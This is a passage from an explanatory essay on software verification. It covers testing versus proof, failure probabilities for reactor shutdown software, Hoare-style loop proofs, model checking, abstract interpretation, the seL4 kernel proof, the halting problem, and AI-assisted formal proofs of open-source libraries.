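# Proof, Testing and Justified Trust in Complex Software

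## What verifying software means, and the two kinds of evidence for it

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what it should. The evidence can come from proof, which is reasoning from the program's text to a conclusion about everything the program could ever do, or from testing, which is running the program, checking the results and inferring how it will behave in future. Most software is only tested, and for a word processor that is usually enough. For software that shuts down a nuclear reactor or steers an aircraft, regulators want to know how strong the evidence is, and engineers have argued for half a century about how to answer them. The argument now extends to driverless cars, language models and AI agents, which are too complex for anyone to prove correct in full.

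### Programs, specifications, faults and failures

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer carries out on whatever inputs it receives. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, for instance which outputs are acceptable for each input. The verification problem is to decide whether a given program satisfies a given specification. Whether the specification is a good one is a separate question. A program that satisfies its specification is correct, but it may still be dangerous if the specification leaves out something its users needed.

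The emergency shutdown program of a nuclear reactor reads temperature, pressure and other sensors. Its specification might require it to send the control rods into the core within a fraction of a second whenever a reading crosses a limit. If a programmer stores the sum of two temperature readings in a variable that is too small to hold it when both are very high, the sum wraps round to a low number, the comparison with the limit comes out wrong, and the rods stay where they are. The undersized variable is a fault, a defect that is in the program from the day the programmer writes it, whether or not both readings are ever very high together. A failure is an occasion when the running program departs from its specification, as this one would if both readings were very high.

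Testers need an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. For the shutdown program, deciding is fairly easy, because engineers can work out from the readings whether the rods should have moved. For other programs it can take judgement, and real oracles sometimes accept a wrong output or reject a right one.

Faults are hard to count. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines a fault as the set of inputs that stop causing failures when a programmer makes a fix. Two programmers may fix the same failure in different ways and so remove different sets. Strictly, then, one can say that a program is faulty, but not that it contains a particular number of faults. The size of a fault does have a clear meaning, which is the probability that an input from real use falls in its set.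 Sizes vary enormously. Strigini and Littlewood cite field data from E. N. Adams of IBM, in which about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Correctness and reliability

A program is either correct or incorrect, and it is correct if it has no faults with respect to its specification. Reliability is a matter of degree, and concerns how rarely the program fails in use. A program with a hundred faults of the kind Adams found, each surfacing once in 5,000 years, would fail about twice a century. It would be incorrect but, for most purposes, very reliable. A program with only one fault could be far less reliable if its most common input triggered that fault.

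The number of faults that testers find is a poor guide to how much they have improved reliability. Strigini and Littlewood report figures from John Musa of AT&T on a telephone system in which 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. A team that spent its time on the other 80% would have made many repairs but barely improved reliability.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues that it makes sense to speak of software reliability because programs run in surroundings that behave unpredictably, which makes their failures unpredictable too. This answers an old objection that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out, and that its faults are there from the start and stay until somebody removes them. The paper accepts that a program is simply correct or incorrect, and that to that extent software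 reliability is "meaningless".

### Why a deterministic program fails as if at random

A program given the same input in the same state will do the same thing each time, so if it failed once, it will fail again under those conditions until someone repairs it. Apparent exceptions usually come from defining "input" too narrowly. If a program fails only when its computer is overloaded, the load is one of its inputs. For the shutdown program, a single input is the whole series of sensor readings during an incident.

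Yet nobody can say when the next failure will come, because nobody knows which inputs the plant will supply or which untried inputs would cause a failure. Even someone who knew every fault could not predict when the program would fail, since that would still depend on what the plant did next. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that only probabilities can express confidence in a program's reliability.

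The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a program receives in real use. Write Q(x) for the probability of input x under that profile, and F for the set of inputs on which the program fails. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the program fails on one input drawn from the profile:

p = Σ Q(x), where the sum runs over every x in F.

F depends on the program and its specification, while Q depends on where the program is used, and a change in either changes p. Suppose the two temperature readings run high together in one emergency out of 500 at one plant, and in one out of a million at another. With no other faults, the same program has a pfd of 0.002 at the first plant and 0.000001 at the second. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of an operating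 system differs greatly from one site to another. When people speak of a product's reliability, they really mean its reliability in a particular environment.

The pfd suits systems that wait until something else goes wrong, and a reactor's emergency shutdown system is the example Littlewood and Strigini give. Calendar time matters little to such a system. What matters is how many times the plant calls on it, and each call is a demand. If the pfd is p, the program handles one demand properly with probability 1 − p. If demands are independent of one another and p stays the same, it handles n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure in n demands is

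1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 demands, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. When this chance is small, it is close to n times p. Treating demands as independent is a reasonable approximation for reactor emergencies, which are normally a long time apart. It is less accurate for a flight control program, because successive sensor readings are nearly the same. Engineers generally state requirements for such programs as failures per hour or per flight.

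The formula also shows how strict those requirements are. A program that runs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that to keep the chance of any failure during the flight to one in a billion, the probability of failure per input must be about 2.8 in a million billion.

### Deductive and inductive support

Proof supports its conclusions by deduction, and testing by induction. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. An inductive argument gives its conclusion some support but does not guarantee it. Even good inductions "may lead from true premises to false conclusions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, which gives the example of a competent but mistaken diagnosis of a rare disease.

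Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program satisfies a specification. It is deductive, and its premises are the text of the program, the rules that define what each instruction does, and the specification itself. Testing is inductive. Because the program shut the reactor down in each of 5,000 simulated emergencies, we infer that it will probably do so in the next one. Evidence about how a team works is also inductive, but weaker. Strigini and Littlewood accept that good practice is probably necessary for reliable software, but at best it shows that teams that follow it produce reliable programs on average, while the regulator is asking whether this particular program is reliable.

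A deductive proof guarantees only what follows from its premises, so a proof about a program cannot show that the computer in the reactor building matches those premises. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who did the most to argue for proof, described a related gap in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*. A programmer produces a fixed text, but any claim that the text is correct is a claim about the computations that take place over time when a machine runs it.

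Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a form of deduction. If 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever a natural number n does, then every natural number has it. If the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true, not merely probable. Proofs about programs constantly use this rule because programs contain loops, which are instructions that the computer repeats. If a statement is true before the first pass through a loop, and each pass leaves it true, then it is true after any number of passes. Dijkstra knew of no other pattern of reasoning that could handle loops.

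### Dijkstra's remark

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) contains the best-known sentence on the subject, which says that testing for faults serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra presented this as a corollary of an argument about a piece of hardware.

A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of critical cases. To do better, they would have to look inside the circuit and reason from its structure, rather than treat it as a black box and observe only its inputs and outputs.

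The remark has exceptions if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and that any passing test shows the absence of bugs for the input it tried. Faster machines have widened the exception a little. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's 2^54 cases would take about seven months. But the 64-bit multiplication of a modern processor has 2^128 cases, which would take about 10^22 years at the same speed. Dijkstra was right that testing cannot deliver certainty for nearly all real programs.

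The remark leaves open how much confidence, short of certainty, testing can give. Dijkstra (1972) went further in *The Humble Programmer*, his Turing Award lecture, adding that a convincing proof is "the only effective way" to raise confidence in a program significantly. This much stronger claim doesn't follow from the multiplier example.

Suppose a tester draws a million pairs of numbers at random, about one in 18 billion of the possible pairs, and the circuit multiplies every one correctly. If the circuit got even one product in 100,000 wrong, the chance of a million correct answers in a row would be (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. That chance doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, just as the accuracy of a random poll of a thousand people barely depends on the country's population.

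The million tests can't rule out a fault that affects only a handful of pairs. Such faults matter in a large program because it has many components. If each of 1,000 components has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being correct. Dijkstra wanted correctness "beyond even the mildest doubt", which random testing doesn't provide. He also saw that nobody knows in advance which multiplications the machine will have to perform. The million tests support a claim about real use only if the numbers in real use are drawn in much the same way as the tester's.

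### What the shutdown program must achieve

Suppose that the regulator requires the shutdown program to have a pfd below 1 in 10,000. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives this figure as the best pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It limits claims that lack a robust justification to around 3 in 10. Plants that need a lower pfd than 1 in 10,000 have to combine systems. The protection system at the Sizewell B power station was required to have a pfd of 1 in 10 million, and its designers backed up the software with a separate hard-wired system.

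ONR allows that better techniques might support a figure below this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers attribute such a hard limit to them, and call it absurd to apply one limit to everything from a protection program of a few lines to an air traffic control network. They also insist that nobody ever knows for certain that a pfd is below a given bound, so any claim needs a stated level of confidence. ONR asks for 95 to 99% confidence.

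Evidence justifies a claim to the extent that the evidence would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the shutdown program passes 500 simulated emergencies, drawn at random from its operational profile, without a failure. If its pfd were 1 in 100 or worse, it would have had less than a 0.7% chance of passing them all. The tests therefore justify the claim that its pfd is below 1 in 100. They give almost no evidence that it meets the actual requirement of a pfd below 1 in 10,000, because a program with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass all 500 about 95% of the time. Showing that the program meets the requirement by testing alone would take far more tests. The justification also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, since a surprising run of successes can still be luck.

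A proof can meet the same standard in a different way. If the program departed from its specification on even one input, no valid proof of its correctness could exist. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. It could pass a proof of a faulty program only if the checker itself had a fault or a premise about the language or the hardware were false. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this kind of evidence bears on whether the program has any faults at all, and does not directly bound how often it fails. If a premise is false, nobody can tell from the proof whether the program will fail once in a million demands or on every one.

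## How a program proof works

Before anyone can prove that a program does what it should, they have to put "what it should do" into mathematical form. The usual form has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition is what must be true once it has finished. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined the two to the program in one formula, which computer scientists now call a Hoare triple and write as

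{P} C {Q}.

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces this approach to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd. Floyd attached statements like P and Q to flowcharts, and Hoare attached them to the text of the program.

Hoare gave a rule for each kind of instruction. The rule for assignment, which stores a new value in a variable, works backwards from the postcondition. For x ≤ 10 to be true after x := x + 1, x + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before it. This condition comes from replacing x with x + 1 in x ≤ 10. When one instruction follows another, the postcondition of the first serves as the precondition of the second. When the program chooses between two branches, both must lead to the postcondition.

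### A loop worked in full

Loops need something more, because a loop may run any number of times. This program adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

```
i := 0
s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
end
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number, zero or more. The postcondition is that s = n(n + 1)/2, the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, and that n still has its original value. Without that last requirement, a program that set both n and s to 0 would pass. The University of Calgary's *Proving the Correctness of a Simple Program* (2010), a course page about a similar loop, includes the same requirement in its postcondition. The program here easily meets it because no instruction changes n.

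The rest of the proof depends on an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and that every pass leaves true. As Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) explain in *Loop invariants*, an invariant is a generalised form of the postcondition, and the postcondition is the special case that holds when the loop stops. Writing i for n in the formula gives most of what we need. The full invariant is

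s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

When n is 4, i and s are both 0 before the first pass. After each successive pass they are 1 and 1, 2 and 3, 3 and 6, and finally 4 and 10. The invariant is true each time, but the proof has to show that it is true for every n.

At the start, i and s are both 0. The formula gives 0 × 1/2 = 0, which matches s, and the precondition guarantees that 0 ≤ n.

Now suppose that the invariant is true and the computer begins another pass, which it does only if i < n. The pass raises i to i + 1 and adds the new value to s, so s becomes

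i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was less than n and both are whole numbers, i + 1 is at most n. So the invariant is still true.

The loop stops when i < n is false. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i must equal n, and s = i(i + 1)/2 becomes s = n(n + 1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

We still have to show that the loop stops, because a Hoare triple is true of any program that never finishes. The usual way is to find a variant, a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't go below zero. Here we can use n − i, which starts at n and drops by 1 each time, so the loop ends after exactly n passes.

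Hoare's proof of his own example omits this step. The program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y and counting the subtractions. Hoare proved in 12 lines that the quotient and remainder are right when it finishes. The proof has no precondition, so it also covers y = 0, where the program subtracts zero forever and the theorem is true only because the program never finishes. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no basis for proving termination. *The nature of loops in programming* (2025) compares finding both an invariant and a variant to pulling two rabbits out of a hat, and proposes using a single mathematical relation in place of both.

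### Why a few checks are enough

These few lines of algebra cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test with n = 4 shows only that the program works for n = 4. The argument about a single pass assumes nothing about i except the invariant and i < n, so it applies to every pass. By induction, the invariant holds after each pass, however many there are.

Proofs deal with branches in a similar way. Symons and Horner point out in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019) that the number of paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 20 two-way branches in a row has more than a million paths. But if the proof states what must be true between each branch and the next, it needs only two checks per branch, or 40 in all.

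The proof above assumes that i and s can grow without limit. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and Hoare listed several things a machine might do when a result is too big, such as stopping or wrapping round to a small number. If s has 16 bits, it can't hold anything above 65,535. The program is correct up to n = 361, where the sum is 65,341. At n = 362 the sum should be 65,703, but s wraps round to 167. This is the same kind of fault as the undersized variable in the reactor's shutdown program, and a tester who tried only small values of n would miss it. To complete a proof based on the machine's actual arithmetic, the programmer would have to either give s enough bits or add n ≤ 361 to the precondition.

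### Verification conditions

Much of this work is mechanical, and tools now do it. Given the program, its precondition and postcondition, and the invariant, a tool works backwards through the body of the loop using the assignment rule. The invariant must be true after the body. So before s := s + i, it must be true that s + i = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. Before i := i + 1, it must be true that

s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n.

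The remaining step is to show that this follows from the invariant and i < n. This implication is a verification condition, a statement of ordinary mathematics that no longer mentions a program. There are similar conditions for the start of the loop, its exit and its variant. A real program produces a great many of them. According to Beckert and Hähnle's *Reasoning and Verification*, tools pass these conditions to separate solvers, often running several in competition. Furia and colleagues used one such tool, Boogie, to check nearly all of the algorithms in their survey.

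Most of these solvers are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine logical search with built-in methods for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. An SMT solver checks a condition by looking for values that would make it false. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the condition is true.

A counterexample may come from a fault in the program or from a poor invariant. If we had left out i ≤ n, the solver could report i = 5, n = 3 and s = 15 as a counterexample at the exit. These values satisfy s = i(i + 1)/2 and make i < n false, but s should be 6, the sum of the numbers up to 3. The program never reaches this state, and restoring i ≤ n rules it out. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give another example, a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, where the obvious invariant is true but too weak to prove the result. A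 solver may also run out of time without an answer, because no procedure can settle every statement about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

Finding the invariant can take ingenuity. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a paper on program verification with small language models, gives an example of a loop that starts with x at 0 and y at 100. Each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, until y is zero or less. To prove that x ends up greater than y, one can use the invariant 5x + 3y = 300, which appears nowhere in the program. The proof doesn't depend on whether the invariant came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, because an invariant that doesn't work will fail one of the checks.

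When the solvers fail to find a proof, a person or an AI system has to build it step by step in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, with some help from automatic search. The assistant turns the result into a complete record of the reasoning, which a small proof checker checks. Nobody then has to trust the author of the proof or the search tools, only the checker. Someone who relies on a solver's bare answer has to trust the solver, which is a much larger program. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) surveys only proof assistants that produce a record a small checker can check.

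### Model checking

Some systems have so few states that a computer can examine them all, without anyone having to find an invariant. A state is a complete record of the system at one moment. A model checker begins with the possible starting states and follows every possible next step from each state until it finds no new ones. If none of the states is forbidden, this proves that the system can't reach a forbidden state. If the checker finds a forbidden state, the steps that led there are a counterexample, which engineers can replay.

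Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, A and B, and technicians may take one offline for maintenance only while the other is online. The software for each channel checks that the other is online and then, as a separate step, switches its own channel off. Each channel can be online, cleared to go offline, or offline, so the pair has nine possible states. A model checker would quickly find the run in which A checks, B checks, A goes offline and B goes offline, which leaves the reactor unprotected. Testers might never see this run, because both checks have to happen in the short interval before either channel switches off. If the engineers merge the check and the switch into one step, the system can reach only three states: both channels online, only A offline, or only B offline. The proof is complete once the model checker has visited all three and found at least one channel online in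 each.

Model checkers can also prove that something does eventually happen, for example that the control rods reach the core after every alarm.

But the number of states multiplies with each added component. Ten channels with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Ten ordinary 32-bit variables have 2^320 combinations, or about 10^96, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The summing program has infinitely many states if n has no upper limit.

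Beckert and Hähnle call this state explosion the bottleneck of model checking, though they describe enormous progress against it since the mid-1980s. Model checkers can use one compact formula to represent a huge set of states, and can exploit symmetry, so that "A is offline" and "B is offline" count as one case. They can also limit the search to a fixed number of steps, which is a good way to find faults, but finding none proves nothing about longer runs. Engineers often check a simplified model instead of the program itself, and then they must also show that whatever is true of the model is true of the program.

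### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation handles large or infinite numbers of states by keeping less information about each variable. An analyser might record only whether a number is positive, negative, zero or some combination of these. It then works through the program using these descriptions. For example, a positive number plus a non-negative one is positive, but a positive number plus a negative one could have any sign, so the analyser records "anything". The descriptions may include states that the program can never reach, but they include every state it can reach. So if none of the included states breaks a rule, the program can't break it either.

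In the summing program, i is zero at first and positive after one pass. The analyser merges these into "non-negative", finds that another pass adds nothing new, and stops. It has proved that i never goes below zero, whatever n is, and the same reasoning works for s. In effect, it has found an invariant that nobody had to supply. But it can't prove that s = n(n + 1)/2, because it tracks only signs.

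Throwing information away causes false alarms. Suppose a program sets x to 5 and y to x − 3, then divides 100 by y. The division is safe because y is 2, but an analyser that records only that x is positive cannot rule out that y is zero, so it gives a warning. Recording the lowest and highest possible value of each variable would remove this false alarm but not others. For example, if x is between 1 and 10 and y is a copy of x, then x − y + 1 is always 1. An analyser that stores only the two ranges will calculate that the result lies between −8 and 10, and will warn against dividing by it. Engineers have to investigate every alarm, so a tool that raises too many is of little use.

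Engineers can keep the number down. Beckert and Hähnle report that engineers have used Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, to prove that the primary flight-control software of Airbus planes is free of run-time errors.

### Weak properties and full correctness

Software is free of run-time errors if it never performs an invalid operation, such as dividing by zero. This doesn't mean that it flies the plane properly. A shutdown program that ignored its sensors and did nothing would also be free of run-time errors. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* puts such properties at the weak end of a scale and full functional correctness at the strong end. Full functional correctness means that everything the program can do meets its specification.

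Weak properties are popular because they are the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification each time. To prove full correctness, someone has to write down everything the program should do, and usually also the loop invariants and the preconditions and postconditions of individual functions. Beckert and Hähnle estimate that these extra annotations can be up to about five times as long as the code, and conclude that the bottleneck is specification, not verification.

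### The seL4 theorem, clause by clause

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a web page from the research group responsible, puts the theorem into plain English, including some later extensions. The kernel's binary code, it says, "correctly implements the behaviour described in its abstract specification and nothing more". The page adds that the specification and the binary code satisfy two security properties, integrity and confidentiality.

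The binary code is the series of machine instructions that the processor carries out. The 2009 proof covered the program written in the language C and assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that the binary code matches the C program, which removes that assumption.

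The abstract specification describes what each operation of the kernel does but not how. It deliberately leaves some choices open. For example, when the kernel decides which program to run next, the specification allows it to pick any program that is ready, or none. The C code picks by priority, which is one of the permitted choices.

"Correctly implements" and "nothing more" together mean that the C program refines the specification, which is to say that the specification allows everything the program can do. A postcondition proved for the specification therefore holds for the code too. The proof of refinement resembles the one for the summing loop. Klein and colleagues defined what it means for a state of the C program to match a state of the specification. They then showed that if the two states match and the C program takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match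 again. They also had to prove more than 150 invariants. One is that whenever a program holds the right to reply to another, the other is waiting for that reply.

Refinement alone would be a weak guarantee, since a kernel that froze immediately would do nothing that the specification forbids. The 2009 proof therefore also shows that the kernel never crashes, and that every call to it finishes and returns control to a user program. In the model, a user program can change any memory it can access in any way, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists several of the many weaker properties that follow, including that the kernel never writes past the end of a block of memory and never loses track of memory it has handed out.

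Integrity means that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that none can read it without permission. Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs, so an ordinary postcondition can't express it. If two runs differ only in a secret, a program without permission to read the secret must get the same information in both. The proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of events.

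The proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and a small amount of unverified code. Heiser (2026) stresses in *seL4* that a program can meet its specification even if the specification is bad.

The theorem also covers only particular versions of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the properties proved for each. One version for 32-bit Arm processors has the full set of proofs, while the version for 64-bit Intel processors has a proof of functional correctness but not of the security properties. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is now finished too, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Heiser reports that, as of March 2026, the proofs applied only to a kernel running on a single processor core, and work on a version for several cores was still in progress.

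## How large a program can be proved correct

The summing loop has six lines, and seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Commercial software can be thousands of times larger. Symons and Horner cite a report that Facebook's system has about 61 million lines. No theorem rules out proofs about large programs, although mathematicians have shown that certain general methods of verification are impossible. The main obstacle has been cost, which AI has changed a great deal since 2025.

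### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Suppose there were a program H that, given the text of any program p and an input, always answered correctly whether p stops on that input. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of p and uses H to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

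Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack, such as squaring whatever number the program receives. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose a method could always recognise squaring programs, meaning programs that return the square of their input. We could use it to find out whether any program p stops on an input x. We would write a new program that takes a number n, runs p on x, throws away the result and returns n². The new program squares its input if p stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. So a method that recognised squaring programs would also solve the halting problem.

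Both theorems are about methods that must give the right answer for every program, and neither rules out a proof about a particular program. The variant n − i, for example, proved that the summing loop stops. Practical tools avoid the theorems because they don't have to succeed on every program without help. A solver may run out of time, an abstract interpreter raises false alarms, and a proof assistant needs a person or an AI system to supply the ideas. Programmers also choose which programs to write, so a team that can't explain why a loop stops can replace it with one it can explain.

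Some programs are still very hard to prove things about, although few engineers ever have to verify one. A program might check each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it runs forever would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Another program might search for a contradiction in a given set of axioms. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough for ordinary mathematics, the search never ends, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proving this requires further axioms.

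Turing and Rice assumed a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine with 8,192 bits of memory has at most 2^8192 states. If it runs for more steps than that with no outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, then, one could find out whether a program stops by waiting, but 2^8192 is about 10^2466, which is far too many steps to wait for in practice.

### Symons and Horner's further argument

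Symons and Horner accept that engineers could treat the halting problem as a special case and ignore it. They therefore offer a separate argument, meant to hold even if the halting problem had a solution. They conclude that nobody can completely verify software that has to do arithmetic. Their conclusion would apply to the summing loop too, despite the proof in the previous section.

The argument comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies models, the structures in which a given set of axioms is true. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the usual addition and multiplication, are the standard model of arithmetic. Non-standard models contain all of these numbers and some extra elements. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem implies that the axioms of arithmetic, if written in first-order logic, have models of every infinite size, so there are infinitely many models with different structures.

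Symons and Horner's argument runs as follows:

1. A program S satisfies a specification H only if every model of H is homomorphic to some model of S, which means that a map from one to the other preserves its structure. To verify S, we have to verify this for every model of H.
2. Nearly all business and scientific software has to do arithmetic. Its specification therefore includes at least Robinson arithmetic, a weak set of axioms that leaves out the rule of induction.
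3. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, these axioms have infinitely many models with different structures.
4. Fallible people wrote S, so we can't assume anything about it in advance. Each model of H needs a separate check.
5. There is some shortest time, greater than zero, that a check can take.
6. Infinitely many checks of at least that length take forever, so nobody can verify S in a finite time.

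The mistake is in step 4. A proof from a set of axioms holds in all of their models, however many there are, and mathematicians rely on this constantly. For instance, a group is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple axioms, and there are infinitely many groups with different structures. One of the axioms requires an identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, as 0 does in addition. If e and f are both identities of a group, then e = ef = f. The first equality holds because f is an identity and the second because e is. This proves that every group has only one identity, but the reasoning in steps 4 to 6 implies that nobody could have proved it.

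The need to check models one at a time comes from the criterion in step 1, which is not how verifiers define correctness. Hoare triples and the seL4 theorem are claims about what happens when a program runs, and proving them doesn't require going through the models of arithmetic.

Symons and Horner discuss a similar objection, which they credit to a reviewer. If we replace homomorphism with elementary equivalence, which requires only that the same sentences be true in both models, then checking one model would be enough. They concede that this "allows us to escape the limit to verification", but reply that elementary equivalence can be too weak, because two infinite models may satisfy the same sentences and still differ in structure. That is true, but a specification consists of sentences, so if the same sentences are true in both models, either both meet the specification or neither does.

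The objection as stated includes the false assumption that all models of Robinson arithmetic are elementarily equivalent. Addition is commutative in the standard model, but in some other models a + b and b + a can differ when a and b are nonstandard elements. The argument still fails, though, because anything provable from the axioms is true in all their models, even if other statements are true in some models and false in others.

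Symons and Horner have a fallback argument for anyone who accepts only standard models. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a sentence G that is neither provable nor refutable in Robinson arithmetic. We can therefore add either G or its negation to the axioms without contradiction, and the two enlarged sets of axioms have different models. Repeating this step produces infinitely many models. Symons and Horner regard them all as standard, on the grounds that they contain only the natural numbers.

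But arithmetic has only one standard model, apart from copies that differ in the names of their elements, and G is true in it. In effect, G states that no number encodes a proof of G, and no ordinary number does. Any model in which G is false must therefore contain an extra element that acts as such a code, which makes the model non-standard. One can relabel the elements of such a model with the natural numbers, but addition and multiplication will then not follow their usual tables. The argument needs infinitely many models, and excluding the non-standard ones leaves only one to check.

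### Ten branches, seL4 and CompCert

Symons and Horner also conclude that all the approaches they survey are tractable only for small systems, "nominally, containing fewer than 10 binary branches", such as a home thermostat. Ten two-way branches in a row make 1,024 paths, so this might be a cautious limit for someone who tests every path by hand, but it is far too low for formal methods. Symons and Horner themselves mention that engineers have used model checking to verify hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states.

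seL4 is a clearer counterexample. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the cost as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Symons and Horner assume in one of their examples that a program has a branch every ten lines. At that rate seL4 would have 870 branches. Part of the cost was a one-off. Klein and colleagues attributed 11 of the 20 person-years to the proof itself and the rest mainly to tools and libraries.

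CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, that the machine code it produces does only what the original C program allows. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every C program and every piece of machine code whether the two behave alike. CompCert avoids this problem because it produces the machine code itself, using steps that its developers have proved safe. The proof covers every program compiled with CompCert, including programs far larger than the compiler.

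Neither project met a theoretical barrier, but both took a great deal of work. The seL4 project averaged 435 lines of verified code per person-year, or about two per working day. At that rate, Facebook's 61 million lines would take 140,000 person-years. This may be an underestimate, because it assumes that the work grows in proportion to the code. Every operation of the seL4 kernel has to preserve all of the kernel's invariants, so doubling both the operations and the invariants would quadruple the number of combinations to check. Engineers can reduce that number by dividing a program into parts that affect one another very little, but an operating system kernel is hard to divide this way.

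### Proofs written by AI

Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small checker can catch their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream for this reason. Kleppmann wrote that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI agent must try again. Kleppmann also expected demand for verification to grow, because people would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than review the code themselves.

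Earlier tools were designed to do less. In 2025 the developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, described dafny-annotator, which uses a language model and a search procedure to add loop invariants and other annotations.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the formal methods company Theorem published a study on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

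The researchers used these existing tests as the source of their specifications, so nobody had to write one for each library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes an automatic conversion of the fuzz tests into formal specifications, which Claude then had to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB. For any such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that a programmer has written into the code.)

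The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a billion inputs a second for a century would test about 3 billion billion of them, a 19-digit number.

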